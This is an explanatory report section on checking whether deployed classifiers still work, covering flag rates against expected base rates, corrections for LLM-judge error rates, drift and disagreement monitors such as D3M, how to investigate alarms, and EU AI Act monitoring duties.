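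Classifiers that identify a text's language can perform poorly when a language is much rarer in use than in their tests. Developers use these classifiers to collect web text in a given language. In *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), Caswell and colleagues trained models to recognise up to 1,629 languages. The models performed well on test data, but when people checked the web text collected for many of the less common languages, only about 5% was in the right language.

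The flag-rate formula explains how both results can be true. Suppose one web page in a million is in a certain language, and a model recognises every such page but wrongly assigns that language to one in 10,000 of the others. In a crawl of a billion pages, it finds all 1,000 pages in the language and adds about 100,000 wrong ones. Only about 1% of the pages it labels as that language are correct, even though the model's specificity is 99.99%. A test set with equal numbers of pages in each language would hardly reveal this.

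A plausibility check might reveal it. If a language with a few thousand speakers seems to have more web pages than one with several million, the developer should suspect false alarms. A speaker of the language can then read 100 of the collected pages in an afternoon to check whether they are really in that language. Labels for unflagged cases were more useful in the earlier example of region B, but when a class is this rare, labeling flagged cases exposes false alarms with little work. It doesn't help find misses, which are scattered among hundreds of millions of unflagged pages.

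### Estimates of people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that these signs appear in 0.01% of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

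OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. Even a very low false-alarm rate matters because one false alarm is enough to count a person. If each user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags 0.003% of messages (a per-message specificity of 99.997%), about 0.15% of users will have a false alarm each week, even if none of them is in danger. This example doesn't describe OpenAI's method, but OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% is only as good as the evidence that its classifier falsely flags a far smaller share of users.

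An expected rate taken from a health survey measures something different from the rate in ChatGPT's logs. Researchers might ask a sample of adults in one country whether they planned suicide at any time in the past year, while the logs contain what users around the world typed in one week.

The difference in time periods alone makes the expected range very wide. Suppose a survey finds that 1% of adults made such a plan in the past year. If each of them was in that state for only one week, about 0.02% of adults would be in it in any given week. If each was in it all year, the weekly figure would be 1%. OpenAI's 0.15% falls between the two, and so would a figure three times higher or lower.

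Other differences add to the uncertainty. Many people in crisis don't use ChatGPT or don't tell it about the crisis, which lowers the expected rate. People who feel unable to talk to anyone else may use it more, which raises the rate. Some users write about a character in a novel or a friend they are worried about, rather than themselves. If the rate is measured per message, a person in distress who writes 200 messages also counts far more than one who writes two.

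A survey can therefore rule out only absurd totals, such as a weekly rate of 10% or zero. A better way to find faults in the classifier is to have clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and a larger sample of unflagged ones with other signs of risk. After an update, operators can use test conversations with known signs of crisis to check whether the classifier still detects them.

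### Comparing topics instead of people

An AI company could also compare flag rates between topics of conversation, without any survey. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to do this. The tool uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to summarise conversations, and groups similar ones into clusters so that staff can study patterns without reading private chats. Claude also scores how concerning each conversation appears. For each cluster, Anthropic compares the average score with the share of conversations that its safety classifiers flagged.

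The concern score replaces the expected rate. A cluster with a high concern score but few flags may contain misses, while one with a low score but many flags probably contains false alarms.

The false alarms included clusters of ordinary programming questions that touched on security or networks. The classifiers also flagged statistics for characters in fantasy games, which list armour, hit points, weapons and the like. They missed some harmful text too. For example, according to Anthropic's announcement of Clio, they sometimes failed to flag it when users asked Claude to translate it.

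These are useful leads for an engineer, but they can't be used to calculate what share of harmful conversations the classifiers missed. The concern score also depends on how Claude interprets the text, so if Claude and the classifiers both misinterpret a slang term, a cluster of conversations that use it will have a low score and few flags, and will look normal.

Averages can also hide harm. Suppose concern scores run from 1 to 5 and a cluster of 2,000 chemistry questions includes 20 requests for help with a weapon. If those requests score 5 and the other questions score 1, the cluster's average is 1.04. Anthropic left clusters below 1.75 out of its chart comparing concern with flags to make the chart easier to read, so this one would not have appeared. Smaller clusters would make the 20 requests easier to see, but very small ones could identify individual users.

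Since 2025 Anthropic has also used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. These reports don't test the safety classifiers.

### When a language model does the counting

Many companies now use a language model as a judge to decide which of another system's outputs are defective or harmful. A judge can label every case even when other labels are scarce, but it is itself a classifier, so the rate it produces is a flag rate. Using that rate as a base rate without correcting it would be the same mistake as counting every positive HIV test as an infection.

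Researchers have therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small human-labeled calibration set to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then corrects the reported rate. Its confidence interval accounts for errors in both estimates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the corrected estimate varies from sample to sample.

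The correction can be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers over several turns of conversation. The judge found only about a fifth of the defect patterns it should have found. With a sensitivity that low, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%. The 29% comes from a sensitivity of 22% and a specificity of 95%, and the 56% comes from a sensitivity of 18% and no false alarms.

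The paper rightly presents this range as an illustration. The researchers measured how many types of defect the judge found, but the formula requires the share of defective turns it flagged. They also assumed the specificities. The direction of the error is more certain than its size, as long as the judge raises few false alarms.

A weak judge also makes the corrected estimate unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a judge that is little better than chance. Suppose a judge reports a 10% defect rate and has a specificity of 95%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the corrected rate is 6.7%, and an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves that rate by about 1.3 points. If its sensitivity is 20%, the corrected rate is 33%, and the same error moves it by four or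 five points.

In *Catching One in Five*, the judge reported no defects on one dataset. Such a zero is evidence about the true rate if the judge's sensitivity on those conversations is known. If 50 of 1,000 conversations were defective and the judge had a 20% chance of catching each, it would almost certainly flag at least one. The paper's claim that a zero reveals nothing without independent human labels is too strong in that case, but operators rarely know the sensitivity for the conversations they are checking. Sensitivity measured on one kind of conversation may not apply to another, and a judge that can't recognise a particular defect will report zero however common it is.

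The same doubt arises whenever a company changes the system the judge monitors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one calibration set works for several models only if the judge assesses them all equally well. A new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. The judge would then miss a larger share of the mistakes, the reported defect rate would fall, and the old correction would make the new model look better than it is. To check for this, the company needs people to label some of the new model's outputs, including some that the judge passed.

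## What other monitoring is needed, and what should follow an alarm?

A classifier can make many more errors while flagging the same number of cases, so an operator needs other checks alongside the flag rate. Several of these also work without labels, by detecting changes in the inputs, in the classifier's confidence, or in how much different versions of a model agree. None of them measures correctness directly, so after an alarm somebody still has to investigate, which often means labelling some cases.

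### Tests for changes in the inputs

The simplest of these methods compares recent inputs with those from an earlier period. For a single input such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two periods in the share of people at or below any age. The population stability index (PSI), which lenders use for credit scores, sorts the values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin. Another approach trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing, the inputs have changed.

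Such tests are good at catching a broken data feed, sometimes before the flag rate moves, but they can also raise many false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five of them for 30 simulated days on US census records, drawing every day's batch from the same data so that any alarm was false. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days on average with 200. The KS test gave almost no false alarms at either size, and it detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. However, the paper is not a reliable guide to setting thresholds. Singh claims that a stricter threshold, meant to allow for testing many inputs at once, greatly reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

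Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that even genuine changes in a model's inputs often have little effect on its performance, and that tests for these changes don't show whether performance has risen or fallen, or by how much.

Input monitors can also miss real failures, which is more dangerous than raising false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the share of flags that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the three input monitors gave a reliable signal. One raised occasional alarms, but it had also done so before the drift began. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected changes in the inputs within 1,000 cases, but missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes in two standard test datasets.

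### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability, often called a confidence, to each answer. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average over a batch of cases is an unbiased estimate of the classifier's accuracy, as Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) prove in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. They also warn that researchers had tested several more complex estimators only on batches of thousands of cases, whereas an operator often has a few hundred.

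Probabilities calibrated for last year's cases may not be calibrated for this year's mix. Białek and colleagues correct for this by training a model to tell old inputs from new ones, which shows what kinds of case have become more common. They then recalibrate the probabilities on the old labelled cases, giving those kinds more weight. On more than 900 combinations of dataset and model, all built from US census data, this gave more accurate estimates overall than the rival methods. The estimated accuracy can be wrong by no more than the average calibration error, so if the probabilities are off by five points on average, the estimate can be off by up to five points.

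Both papers assume that a case with given inputs is as likely to be positive as before. Kivimäki and colleagues also assume that the system "is working properly", which is what the operator wants to find out.

When Region B's classifier worked, 80% of flagged cases were positive and 95% of unflagged cases were negative. If the operator uses those figures as confidence levels, the estimated accuracy at a 20% flag rate is 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 95% = 92%, which is correct. After the failure, 9% of cases are flagged, and the estimate rises to 0.09 × 80% + 0.91 × 95% = 93.7%, although true accuracy has fallen to 81%.

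### Disagreement between versions of a model

Different versions of a model that fit the training data well tend to agree on familiar cases, because the data largely determine the answers there, but they can disagree more on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) introduces D3M, a monitoring method based on this idea.

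D3M gives a neural network a range of plausible final layers instead of one. Before launch, the operator takes a batch of ordinary cases, samples answers from 5,000 versions of the model, and records the highest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the main model. The operator repeats this 1,000 times to find the normal range of that maximum. After launch, D3M calculates the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen limit, such as the 90th percentile of the normal values.

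Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where models are known to do worse on the new data:

| Change in the data | Detected with 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| Newly collected photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
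| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

These figures somewhat overstate D3M's performance, because they include only training runs in which it raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of ordinary batches. Results for small batches also varied widely from run to run. With 50 cases, an older disagreement method called Detectron detected more of the changes than D3M in the heart-disease data (82%) and the photographs (83%), but unlike D3M, it needs the training data during live use.

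The same experiments included a test for changes in the classifier's outputs, which is similar to the flag-rate check. In batches of 50 cases, it detected the change in 46% of the heart-disease batches, 87% of the tissue-slide batches and only 12% of the photograph batches. The new photographs probably contained a similar mix of objects to the old ones, so the classifier's totals changed little even though it made more mistakes.

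D3M also did well on the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, where the model predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The model lost little accuracy over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, its performance fell. D3M and the rival methods all detected the change.

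The proof behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for any given input has not changed. The Swedish chlamydia variant broke that assumption, because infected samples began to look like uninfected ones. Every version of a model trained on the old samples could have given the same wrong answer.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests directly whether accuracy on unlabelled data has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The method trains a small second model on labelled cases to predict whether the classifier's answer is right, using 12 signals such as the classifier's highest probability and the gap between its two most likely answers. Averaging these predictions gives one estimated accuracy for the labelled test data and another for the new data.

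The filter approves the classifier only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has not fallen by more than the margin. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive". An ordinary alarm sounds only when there is strong evidence of a fault. A small batch tends to provide too little evidence for either, so the filter returns "inconclusive" while the alarm stays silent, which an operator may mistake for a sign that the classifier is working.

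Pouget and colleagues tried the filter on satellite images of land use, online comments that might be toxic, and microscope images of cells. With a margin of zero, it made the right decision in 82% to 100% of tests, depending on the data. In about 8,400 of the tests on satellite images, the classifier's accuracy had fallen by more than three points, and the filter never approved it. This is less evidence than 8,400 independent tests would give, because all of the nearly 29,000 tests on those images reused three trained models and 46 batches of new data.

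The filter doesn't cover label shift, and its guarantee depends on the second model staying calibrated on the new data. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small sample of the new data from time to time and adjusting the margin. For example, if the estimated accuracy is five points too high on the new data but correct on the test data, the margin shrinks from a permitted drop of seven points to two.

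### Faults that were there from the start

| Method | Main assumption | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | The expected rate is right | Extra misses and false alarms that cancel out |
| Input tests | Unchanged inputs mean unchanged accuracy | A positive case that now looks negative |
| Average confidence | The probabilities are still calibrated | Errors made with high confidence |
| D3M | The right answer for given inputs is the same | Errors that all versions of the model share |
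| Suitability filter | Confidence still predicts correctness as before | A change in the base rate |

None of these methods can detect a fault that was present from the first day if the method's standard of comparison comes from the faulty system. OxRec's swapped formulas are an example of such a fault. A method that uses labelled validation data could have revealed the swap, but only if the operator had run the validation cases through the software that probation officers used.

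The operator needs an independent standard to catch such a fault, which could be an outside base rate for each group or a set of test cases with known correct outputs. The operator runs these test cases through the live system before launch and after every update. In OxRec's case, calculating one long-term prisoner's score by hand from the published formula would have exposed the swap.

### Finding the cause

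Retraining the model is often the wrong response to an alarm. *What Changed?* recommends retraining only when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. It recommends reweighting or recalibrating if only the inputs have changed, and collecting new data if the new cases hardly resemble the old ones. None of these steps repairs a broken data feed, and retraining on corrupted data may make the model worse.

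The operator should first save the inputs, outputs and a record of the software version, then check the data feeds and the code. These checks often take hours rather than weeks and may end the inquiry. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists completeness, freshness and consistency among the qualities data should have. The operator can look for blank fields, check that today's records are from today, and confirm that related fields, such as postcode and region, still match. Rerunning stored cases will show whether the software still gives the same answers as before the alarm.

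If the data and code seem sound, the operator can break the gap down by group and by input. Suppose region B's 1,000 cases come equally from four clinics, so each should have 50 flags. One clinic has 50 and the others have 13, 13 and 14. A regional fall in the disease would probably have lowered the count at all four clinics, so the operator should look for something the other three share, such as a laboratory or record-keeping software.

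A second instrument can then test the same cases, which rules out differences in case mix. If the second instrument also has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it will flag about 200 of the 1,000 cases if the base rate is still 20%, or about 90 if the rate has fallen to 5.3%. The comparison is useless if both instruments have the same weakness, as the Abbott and Roche tests did. When the two disagree, either could be wrong, as officials in the Wolverhampton case found.

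### Labelling cases that the classifier did not flag

The last step is to obtain verified answers for a random sample that includes unflagged cases. For every 1,000 cases in region B, a healthy classifier leaves 800 unflagged, of which 40 (5%) are positive. The failing one leaves 910 unflagged, of which 150 (16.5%) are positive. A random sample of 200 unflagged cases should contain about 10 positives if the classifier is healthy and about 33 if it is failing. Chance would rarely raise the healthy count above 16 or lower the failing count below 23, so 200 verified answers are enough to tell the two apart.

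Flagged cases are easier to label, but they can't include any misses. The table compares what the operator would find in four situations. In the fourth, a software fault discards 55% of the flags at random and records those cases as negative.

| | Correct among 200 flagged cases | Positive among 200 unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy classifier, base rate 20% | 160 | 10 |
| Sensitivity falls to 25% | 111 | 33 |
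| Base rate falls to 5.3% | 95 | 2 |
| Software loses 55% of flags | 160 | 28 |

An operator who labelled only flagged cases would miss the software fault, because the remaining flags are correct as often as before. The operator would also find it hard to tell the fall in sensitivity from a real fall in the prevalence of the disease.

Labels from both groups also provide the missing quantities in the flag-rate formula. If 56% of the 90 flagged cases and 16.5% of the 910 unflagged cases are positive, the region has about 50 true positives and 150 missed positives per 1,000 cases. The base rate is therefore still 20%, and sensitivity is 25%. With 200 unflagged labels, sensitivity could reasonably be anywhere from 20% to 33%, a range narrow enough to justify action.

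Rare conditions need far more labels, because at a base rate of 1%, a sample of 200 unflagged cases would contain only about two positives even if the classifier missed every one. The people who label the cases should not see the classifier's output, since it might influence them. Labelling a few random cases every month gives the operator a baseline to compare with when an alarm goes off.

### Who decides, and whether to stop the system

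Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital could log D3M's alerts for periodic review by data stewards or a governance committee. That may suit a gradual decline, but a monthly meeting would have been too slow in Wolverhampton, where the laboratory reported tens of thousands of false negatives in about six weeks. The operator should name someone in advance who can stop the system on the day of an alarm. That person should not be from the supplier, or a manager whose targets depend on keeping the system running.

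Whether to stop using the classifier after an alarm depends on how its errors affect people and what would replace it. Region B has about 115 cases a week, and the failing classifier misses 110 more positives per 1,000 cases than a healthy one, or about 13 more a week. If the alarm is as likely to be false as true, each week of delay means an average of six or seven more missed patients. The person in charge can weigh that against the cost of sending 115 samples a week to another laboratory.

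If no other laboratory is available, switching the classifier off could be worse than leaving it on, since it still finds 50 of every 200 ill people. The health service could keep treating people who test positive but stop telling everyone else that they are well. When a flag triggers a harmful action, the operator can suspend that action and leave the classifier running. HMRC, for example, could have kept flagging families but continued paying their Child Benefit until someone had checked each case.

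Any of these choices requires a fallback that staff are ready to use, which the Dutch probation services lacked when they learned of OxRec's faults. Once the operator has repaired a fault, the cases it affected also need rechecking, starting from the date the fault began.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in credit, public benefits and policing. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that built the system, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must also monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

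Many of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

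The status of Article 72 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products. But monitoring under Article 72 is meant to check that a system still meets the Act's other requirements, which are among the postponed obligations. It is hard to see how much an authority could enforce before those requirements take effect.

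Article 72 doesn't require flag rates for subgroups. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people, but the provider can measure that before launch.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to publish the results of a yearly audit. The results must include the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and of each race or ethnicity. The auditor compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate instead of an expected rate, so a fault that halved every group's rate would leave the comparison unchanged.
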